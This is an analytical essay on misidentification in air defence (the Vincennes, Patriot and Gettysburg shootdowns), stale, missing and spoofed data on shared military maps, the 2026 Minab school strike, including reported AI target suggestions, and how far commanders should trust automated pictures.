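After a mistaken shootdown, investigators can sometimes compare what the sensors recorded with what the crew said and believed. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, which wasn't friendly in the military sense but posed no threat. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet, and in 2024 another American cruiser shot down a jet from its own carrier group. Each time the radar had detected a real aircraft, but the people who fired misidentified it.

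### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the findings of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded every track second by second.

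The tapes show that the sensor data on the airliner was correct. The radar recorded a steady climb from takeoff until the missiles hit it. The aircraft answered IFF challenges with a civilian code throughout, and Aegis never attached a military code to its track.

The military code appeared on a separate console, where the identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selected symbol moved with the aircraft, but the console kept sending identification challenges to the area around the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor saw the code, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large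 screen.

The supervisor had also looked at the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared. But Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, so checking it didn't correct the mistake.

One officer questioned the label when he saw the aircraft climbing slowly. He jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two men recalled recognising the aircraft as a regular airline service and telling a senior officer, who didn't recall hearing them. The published timeline doesn't show anyone on Sides passing this on to Vincennes.

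### A climb that people called a descent

In the last minute before the launch, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers, repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The table compares the ship's recorded data with what crew members later remembered. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's system | What a crew member recalled |
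|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Fogarty considers several explanations, and more than one may be true. Medical officers who studied the case thought stress had led the coordinator to fit the data to the attack he expected. He may also have called out only the distance, which was shrinking from 15 miles towards 9, and listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet. The remembered figure of 7,800 feet matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

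Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, believed an F-14 was diving at him. His large screen couldn't show altitude in real time, and he normally relied on his operators to read the small display that could. His air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but didn't check it, later explaining that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun.

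His superiors couldn't check the picture either. The task force commander was aboard another ship without a usable live data link, so he relied on a voice report about an F-14 when he approved the attack. He told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. Afterwards, his headquarters reported that Vincennes had shot down an F-14, and Vincennes reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. Officers passed this false account up the reporting chain while the correct data was still on the tapes.

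### The track number that changed hands

At about 0647 Greenwich time, Vincennes reported the airliner over Link 11, the older naval data link, as track 4474. Within about a minute, operators were following it as 4131. Sides had detected the same aircraft by then, so the link most likely merged the two ships' tracks and kept only one number.

By 0652 the number 4474 was assigned to a different aircraft, 110 miles from Vincennes, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. An operator on the cruiser selected it for five seconds, and the system dropped it 40 seconds later. Analysts have suggested that somebody asked for 4474, thinking it was still the airliner's number, and received the other aircraft's data.

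The speeds support this idea. After the attack, Vincennes reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, very close to the other aircraft's speed, though the airliner never exceeded about 385 knots on the tapes. The timing fits less well, because the system had dropped 4474 before the coordinator began to call out a descent, according to the report's timeline. The published data give only one altitude for the other aircraft, so they don't show whether it was descending.

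Fogarty ruled out a track crossover because no two aircraft had the same Link 11 number at the same time. But an operator can use an outdated number even if the link assigns each number to only one aircraft at a time. The console selections of the captain, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer could settle the matter, but investigators couldn't recover them.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal and sent the adviser a private letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought one more fact was unlikely to have changed the decision. He recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary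 of Defense agreed.

Crowe was probably right that removing the F-14 label alone wouldn't have saved the airliner, since the ship had already marked it as an assumed enemy. He is less convincing on altitude, which Fogarty found to be one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

### A Patriot battery and a Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery guarding the base shot down the second jet, killing both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's comparison of this loss with the Gettysburg case, summarises the American and British findings.

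In this case the machine's label was wrong. According to the American board, the battery classified the Tornados as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its crew therefore believed the battery was under attack and fired in self-defence. The board thought the jet's IFF was probably not working, so the crew had no friendly reply to contradict the label.

The British inquiry also questioned the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement and the training. The battery lacked the communications equipment to receive the wider air picture, so its crew couldn't easily learn what other units knew about the returning jets. Shukla argues that a deliberate pause might have given the system time to correct the classification, or the crew time to compare the track with other information, especially as nobody expected such missiles in that area.

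Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass an air defense battery and 1 percent have broken identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, so ten don't answer the battery's IFF signals. If the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile in the same period, ten of the 11 objects that don't answer are friendly. Speed and flight path should help distinguish the aircraft from the missile, but not if the criteria for classifying an object as a missile are broad enough to include a jet coming in to land.

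On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Both losses involved Patriots, but they didn't necessarily have the same cause.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of the 21st the group made its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and then spent several hours defending itself against drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Late that night the cruiser detected two approaching objects, which were F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier.

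About a minute after the detection, by Shukla's timeline, Gettysburg fired at the leading jet. The jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About 40 seconds after the first launch, the cruiser fired at the second jet, which accelerated and manoeuvred. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, its pilot recalled in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire.

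Accounts differ on when the two launches happened. Air Force Times puts both between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu (Greenwich time), while Shukla puts the first at 11:24. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. as local time, and TWZ says the jet's crew saw the missile shortly before 2 a.m. local time. The Zulu times are probably right to within a minute or so, because the Red Sea is three hours ahead of Greenwich, and 11:25 p.m. Zulu on the 21st would be 2:25 a.m. on the 22nd, the date the Navy uses.

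The radar located the jets, but other sensors that could have helped were limited. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. It failed at about 6 p.m. Zulu and came back just after 9, more than two hours before the launches, so that evening's outage can't by itself explain the mistake. But investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity, which can fail even when the link is running.

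The IFF faults were more varied. Crew members described several kinds to investigators, and the Navy's report also mentions "spiral tracks". The Cooperative Engagement Capability in the table is a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

| Fault | What an operator would see | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | An old reply | The reply no longer shows where the aircraft is |
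| No display of Mode 5, the secure military code | No reply | A friendly jet looks silent |
| IFF not correlating with the Cooperative Engagement Capability | A reply that isn't joined to the shared track | The track has no friendly identity |

Failing to join a correct reply to a correct radar track is an association error.

Operators may not recognize any of these faults, because a friendly jet whose reply doesn't appear looks the same as an enemy that never replied. According to Air Force Times, the display tagged the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The cruiser's team then took them for cruise missiles like the ones they had been fighting all evening. The team also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which made a missile seem more likely.

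The captain had reason to be confused about which aircraft were still flying. The strike group had given some of the strike jets new defensive tasks that evening, and the captain called his superiors with concerns about the change. Shukla says nobody on the carrier's air wing could recall anyone from the cruiser's air-defence team attending the rehearsal for the strike, and that the cruiser had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for defensive fighters and the zones in which ships and jets could both engage targets.

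### Faults that stopped in the logbook

Many people knew that the cruiser's equipment was unreliable. An article carried by Ubirata Online says the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in its core interoperability system early in the deployment. Shukla adds that a watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the final five hours before the shootdown, the IFF failed and was reset five times, about twice the average rate. Nobody reported these failures to the strike group.

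TWZ reports that the watch team at the time of the launch didn't know IFF wasn't working, because information about the failures hadn't been properly passed on. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query is evidence that it is hostile only if the ship's IFF works. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile, and that 80 percent of friendly aircraft normally answer while hostile ones never do. If the IFF works, silence raises the chance to about 36 percent. If it is broken, the ship receives no answer from friendly or hostile aircraft, and the chance stays at 10 percent. Because the screen looks the same in both cases, a team that hasn't been told about the fault can put the chance at 36 percent when it should still be 10.

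The rules for reporting faults may have made short failures easy to overlook. The Navy publication that Shukla quotes defines an equipment casualty partly as a fault that the crew can't correct within 48 hours, but a reset may take minutes. If eleven failures a day lasted ten minutes each, the ship would have no working IFF for nearly two hours a day, without any failure coming close to 48 hours. The strike group's standing orders still required fully working IFF, so this doesn't excuse the crew. A count of resets would have been more useful to the next watch than a list of equipment out of action.

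Software could send that count automatically. This would detect a device that shuts down, but it might miss a fault in which IFF replies arrive but are never attached to a track, because the radar, the IFF and the network could each pass their own tests. The crew could check the whole system by comparing the screen with the flight schedule. If the schedule has eight jets in the air and the cruiser's screen shows only five friendly labels, either three have landed or something is wrong, and a call to the carrier would show which. On the night of the shootdown, that call would have corrected the belief that everyone was back on board.

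### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

People on the carrier had better information. Shukla says the leading jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers when the cruiser fired, so one part of the strike group was talking to an aircraft that another part had taken for a missile. At 11:25 the group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, where the group had been showing an enemy cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

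The battle watch captain, a duty officer for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reported that other calls to stop were either not heard or ignored.

An earlier order might not have prevented the attack on the second jet. If the launches really were 40 seconds apart, somebody had only that long to understand the mistake, order a cease-fire and reach the cruiser's crew. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators nevertheless thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The remaining four minutes still mattered because the cruiser had targeted a third aircraft and could have fired again.

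The group worked under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This saves time during a missile attack, but it relies on the superior noticing a mistake quickly. In this case no superior objected, so the cruiser continued.

Investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also said that his team couldn't help him regain an understanding of the situation, and that action at several levels could have prevented the attack. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the strike group's total accumulated risk.

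### The aircraft lost in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait at the start of March 2026. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that friendly fire is the established cause and that data compiled for the US Congress lists the losses that way. Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ, says all the crews survived and relays initial reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three aircraft. Sources for CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also blamed Kuwaiti forces. A fighter pilot's mistake alone wouldn't make this a case of automated tracking, though a false track could have misled the pilot.

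It is also too early to use the F-16 crash near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 as an example. The US military says another American aircraft incorrectly targeted the jet, but is still investigating (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

### Bad automation, bad training or bad reporting

In all three earlier cases, a wrong identity survived because contrary evidence didn't reach the person deciding or didn't change their mind. On Vincennes, the adviser didn't read the screen that showed the correct altitude, and the captain heard the words "commercial aircraft" but still believed the aircraft was a threat. The Patriot crew lacked equipment that could have received information from other units. On Gettysburg, the system could fail to link a friendly reply to its track, and the watch didn't know about these failures.

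Automation was most at fault in the Tornado case, because the battery misclassified the aircraft. Aegis tracked the Iranian airliner correctly, but it was poorly designed because a console could follow one aircraft while still sending IFF challenges to the area that aircraft had left. Automation also accounts for a large share of the blame in the Gettysburg shootdown. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF interoperability problem affected the fleet "across the board", and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system.

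More than 30 American surface warships took part in the wider fighting, so a problem across the fleet can't by itself explain why Gettysburg fired. The cruiser had faults of its own, and other ships may never have had a friendly jet approach at the wrong moment. Breaking Defense says the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the attack.

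The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little integrated training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake. It doesn't mention the equipment faults. That is a serious omission, even in a one-paragraph summary, because a reader could conclude that the crew had misread a system that was working properly.

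Training still matters, and with more practice alongside the strike group, Gettysburg's crew might have known the jets' return routes and whom to call. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives. But readiness ratings didn't measure how the air-defence team on Vincennes would handle an airliner during a gunfight. The ship had the highest ratings before it deployed, and Fogarty judged the team experienced and qualified in every position but one, though it had never been in combat and had missed two exercises because the ship left early.

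Bad reporting explains more of what the cases have in common, though it took different forms. People on Vincennes gave false reports that the machine's data contradicted, while people on Gettysburg failed to pass on accurate information about the machine itself. A general instruction to trust the display more would have helped Rogers on Vincennes but could have made the mistake on Gettysburg worse.

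Some warnings did arrive, so better reporting wouldn't have been enough either. Rogers acknowledged the suggestion of a commercial flight, and the strike group heard the pilot's plea but gave no order for minutes. A crew could agree in advance that after any credible report of a friendly or civilian aircraft, someone must read the track's altitude, speed and IFF reply aloud before anyone fires. At 385 knots the airliner covered about half a nautical mile in five seconds, so Rogers would have had time for this check, though a captain facing a missile already close to the ship might not.

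These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often such checks work. Crews may have corrected many wrong labels before anyone fired, and those corrections rarely lead to a published investigation. The Navy could learn more by searching its ships' recordings for tracks relabeled from hostile to friendly, and finding out what evidence prompted each correction and how long the correction took.

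## Why a map that looks current can hold old, missing or false data

In the three shootdowns, the radars were tracking real aircraft in real time, but a shared map also holds much older information and some that was never true. It may still show a tank at a position it left ten minutes ago, or a ship in a port it never visited, with the same symbols it uses for live tracks. It may also omit a company whose radio has failed.

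### How quickly a sighting ages

Five minutes after its last report, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could be up to 3 kilometres from its reported position. If it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 28 square kilometres. After one minute the area is only about 1.1 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the time. The vehicle may also have stopped and be closer to its reported position.

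The same arithmetic gives an expiry time. If artillery needs the position to within 100 metres, a sighting of this vehicle stays usable for ten seconds, and one of a soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second for a little over a minute. An intelligence officer who only needs to know whether there are tanks in the district can use the same sighting for hours. A single expiry time for every object and user will therefore be wrong for most of them.

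Messages can carry an expiry time, but designers still have to choose what the display does when that time passes. Deleting the symbol keeps the map tidy, but the user may think a tank has left when it is only out of sight. Fading the symbol keeps the tank on the map, but the user may not be able to tell whether the sighting is ten minutes or two hours old. A last-seen label such as "09:14" is exact, but such labels clutter a map that shows hundreds of objects. Friendly symbols should probably stay longest. If a platoon is in a wood when its tracker fails, and its symbol disappears two minutes later, an artillery officer may conclude that the wood is empty.

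The label also has to count from the time of the sighting. Suppose a drone films a vehicle at 09:14, the message waits for a radio link until 09:30, and an analyst corrects a spelling mistake in the record at 10:05. A label that reads "updated 10:05" makes the sighting look 51 minutes more recent than it is.

### Why fixed sites often have no expiry time

The coordinates of a bridge or a barracks stay correct for decades, but its database entry still needs an expiry time because people can put the structure to a new use. Suppose 1 percent of the buildings on a target list change use each year. After ten years without a review, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, of the entries would list the wrong use. On a list of 1,000 buildings, that is about 96.

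Reviewing the entries takes analysts' time, and peacetime commanders may see little urgency in it. Deleting old entries automatically would be a poor substitute, because a command could find on the first day of a war that half its list had been deleted. A safer rule would keep old entries but bar anyone from approving a strike based on them until an analyst had checked a recent image.

The main American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

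### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

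The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump has cast doubt on American responsibility, and the number of missiles that hit the school remains uncertain.

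Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the count by Minab's prosecutor. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars puts the toll between 157 and 168. That estimate is the best supported because Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. A letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175. The highest figure comes from a CNN report that Iranian state media had counted 168 children and 14 adults. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total, so CNN may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

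Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command, the headquarters running the war, data that still labelled the building a military target.

The Decoder reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, and that other people later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before. The two accounts support each other, though they could come from the same person or document.

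Commanders may also have known that the data was old. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. If that is right, adding expiry dates to the database wouldn't have been enough, because commanders could have bypassed those too.

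Two other safeguards might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, which checks the underlying intelligence. It is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it. The other is the list of sites that US forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew this list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

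### What part AI played

Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System heavily in the war on Iran. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer describes how Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and other data into a common picture, and helped choose which unit should strike a target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

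None of these accounts shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, and the wrong entry predated the war in which the military used them by several years. In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error. But Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This summary of Bloomberg's report comes from Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a strongly partisan account that doesn't explain what the overreliance consisted of.

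Human error and overreliance on AI can both be part of the explanation. If software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each one against recent images, the checks take 333 hours, which requires about 28 analysts working 12-hour shifts. A command without those analysts has to strike fewer targets or skip checks. Some targeting experts want software to compare entries with public sources such as Google Maps and send contradictions to a person. In this case, that comparison might well have revealed the school, which had its own website.

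The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion than "human error", finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the idea that a strike on the base had hit the school by accident. This is compatible with the account of stale records, because attackers can deliberately aim at a building they wrongly believe is military. The dispute is about how much the attackers were obliged to check before acting on that belief. The State Department doesn't consider the UN report credible, and Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

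The Pentagon's own findings could settle some of this. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted them in April, and Bloomberg said the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the elections on 3 November. By early December it did not appear to have published them. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) had to rely on public evidence when they assessed the strike's legality in mid-November in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

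The delay also affects other targets. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned, and that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. Analysts who can't see why one entry was wrong will find it harder to look for similar errors.

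### When the data stops coming

Missing data is harder to notice than old data because the map may show no symbol at all. Enemy jamming or hills can cut a radio link, and a shell can destroy the vehicle that was sending. Some units also switch off their transmitters because an enemy with direction finders can locate a unit when it transmits its position.

An empty area on the map may mean that a sensor searched it and found nothing, or that no sensor searched it. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30 percent chance that tanks are hidden in a wood, and a drone would detect them 60 percent of the time. If the drone searches the wood and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 15 percent. If jamming prevents the search, the chance stays at 30 percent. Shading each area of the map by the time of its last search would distinguish the two cases.

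Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, an American battalion commander, faced this problem in April 2003 when his unit seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad. David Talbot describes the battle in *How Technology Failed in Iraq*, a 2004 article in MIT Technology Review. Marcone had almost no information on what defended the bridge, and then received a warning that one Iraqi brigade was approaching. Three brigades arrived, with at least 25 tanks and thousands of soldiers. The headquarters in the rear had better intelligence, but fast-moving units had moved out of range of the communications links that could carry it.

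Missing reports can also bias the remaining data, because the units in most trouble are often the most likely to stop reporting. If 80 of a brigade's 100 vehicles report an average of 60 percent fuel, the dashboard shows 60 percent. If the other 20 are cut off at the front with 20 percent each, the true average is 52 percent, and the dashboard's figure omits the vehicles that need fuel most. The dashboard should show "80 of 100 reporting" next to the average.

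### Local copies and catching up

A headquarters can keep working through an outage if its computers hold a local copy of the map. The copy should show prominently when it last received data, or users may take an hour-old map for a live one. Users can still add to their local copy, so if two headquarters are cut off, their maps will gradually diverge.

When a lost link returns, the software has to reconcile conflicting edits made while it was down. The simplest rule is to keep the latest edit. Suppose a company sees at 09:50 that a bridge is down and enters this at 10:05. At 10:10 a brigade analyst marks the bridge as open, using a photograph taken at dawn. Under that rule, everyone's map shows an open bridge. Keeping the latest observation instead would give the right answer here, but for something as important as a bridge, the software should keep both entries and ask a person to decide.

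Deleted data can also reappear. If brigade deletes a ghost track while a company's tablet is offline, the tablet still has the track and may send it back as though it were new. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of the deletion and apply it when the tablet reconnects.

The order in which a system sends stored messages after an outage also affects how current the map is. If 500 vehicles report every ten seconds, an hour's outage leaves 180,000 position messages waiting. Over a link that carries 20 messages a second, sending them all takes two and a half hours, during which the map shows old positions. Sending only each vehicle's latest position takes 25 seconds, and the system can send the older positions when the link is less busy.

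If the outage lasts, the staff switches to voice reports. US units plan for this by listing primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods of communication, which might be the data network, a satellite link, voice radio and a messenger, in that order. A voice net carries far less than a data network. If each report takes 15 seconds, one net carries at most four a minute, so a headquarters has to decide beforehand which reports it can do without. Units that are hiding their transmissions may still be able to listen, or may send short reports at agreed times.

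Staff who keep a paper map should write the time next to each mark. They should also enter the important voice reports into the system before anyone relies on the restored screen, which may otherwise show older information than the paper map.

### False data that arrives correctly

Encryption and authentication protect a message from outsiders. They can show that it came from a sender with the right keys and that nobody altered it on the way, but the contents can still be false.

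In satellite spoofing, false navigation signals lead a receiver to calculate the wrong position. If a drone's receiver is off by 2 kilometres, the drone will misreport its own position by that distance, and usually the position of everything its camera detects. The research group C4ADS, in *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), counted 9,883 suspected cases around Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 civilian ships.

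Inertial sensors can reveal a sudden jump in the drone's position according to satellite navigation. If that position moves 2 kilometres in one second, the drone would have had to fly at 7,200 kilometres an hour. A slow drift is harder to catch because it resembles the normal error of the inertial sensors. A friendly radar that detects the drone somewhere else is a better check. A second drone in the same area may not help, because the same false signal can shift both.

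Ships broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System, a civilian safety system that does not authenticate their messages. In June 2021, tracking websites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both still moored in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, who analyses ship-tracking data, later found false tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels. This data is still worth adding to a military map because most ships broadcast true information, but the map should mark positions reported only by the ship itself.

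A decoy can fool both the software and the person checking it, and the map then shows a real weapon at the decoy's exact position. In August 2022 a Ukrainian official said that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

An intruder with a stolen password can also make false entries under a real user's name, or read the map to learn where everybody is. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had used a compromised defence ministry email account to send DELTA users fake security updates containing malware.

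| Source of the falsehood | What may still be genuine | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed satellite position | The sender and the encryption keys | Inertial sensors, or a radar that sees the vehicle elsewhere |
| False ship report | The ship's name | A camera, radar or satellite image |
| Decoy | The video, the message and the location | A different kind of sensor, or watching for longer |
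| Stolen account | The username and password | Unusual activity, or a call to the account's owner |

Provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from, help after somebody discovers that some of the data is false. If a drone received spoofed signals between 10:00 and 10:40, a staff with good records can find everything the drone reported in those 40 minutes, along with every fused track that used those reports. Without the records, the staff has to distrust the whole map or guess which symbols to remove.

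### The security memo on NGC2

The US Army found weaknesses of this kind in an early prototype of its new NGC2 system. In a memo dated 5 September 2025, which Breaking Defense and Reuters reported the following month, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk". Any authorised user could reach all its applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. The Army couldn't see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

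The missing activity records may affect the map's reliability as much as the open access does. If an intruder moved a friendly unit's symbol, the staff might not be able to tell who had moved it or what else that person had changed. A shared data layer also increases the potential damage, because an intruder with one stolen account could reach information that older systems kept separate.

The Army replied that it had mitigated the problems, and its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Anduril, which led the team building the prototype, called the findings an outdated snapshot. Palantir said the assessors had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. Early prototypes often have serious flaws, and the Army deserves credit for its own staff's blunt account of these. But its public reply included no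 retest that outsiders could examine, and the testers whom GAO cites still planned further work on security weaknesses after the exercise in early 2026.

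## How far a commander should trust an automatically updated picture

A commander needs the map to fight, but can't check every symbol on it when it changes hundreds of times a minute. So the commander has to decide which symbols to act on at once and which to question first.

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is for the current task and conditions. Over-reliance means acting on a system's output more readily than its reliability justifies, and under-reliance means ignoring output that is usually right. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, as when a commander shells a wood because software marked a tank there, without looking at the image, or drives into an ambush because the map showed no enemy there.

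The crew of USS Vincennes relied too little on the Aegis system's altitude data and too much on a military code from a separate console, so it would not have been good advice to tell them either to trust the machine more or to trust it less. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the incident as a case of under-reliance because the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner, which is only partly right.

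The same problem arises on any map that mixes kinds of data. Suppose a map shows 900 friendly vehicles that report their own positions, 99.9 percent of them correctly, and 100 enemy vehicles that software has labelled, 70 percent of them correctly. About 97 percent of the symbols are right. A commander who trusts every symbol 97 percent will trust the friendly ones slightly too little and the enemy ones far too much. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use to define trust between soldiers, ties trust to competence at an assigned task, and trust in a map should be at least as specific.

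### Seeing, understanding and predicting

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose eight enemy fuel trucks appear beside a wood on an officer's map. Seeing them is the first level. Realising that they have probably come to refuel tanks hidden in the wood is the second, and expecting those tanks to attack in the morning is the third.

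An automatically updated map helps a commander most with perceiving what is there. It shows a group of trucks sooner and in the right place. But an officer who plotted the trucks by hand had to think about each one, and might have noticed that they had been 10 kilometres further back the day before. The automatic map doesn't show yesterday's positions unless somebody asks for them.

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people navigation decisions to make with an expert system that did some or all of the work. When the system failed, people who had left everything to it were slower than the others to decide on their own. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people watching a machine work on the problem instead of working on it themselves.

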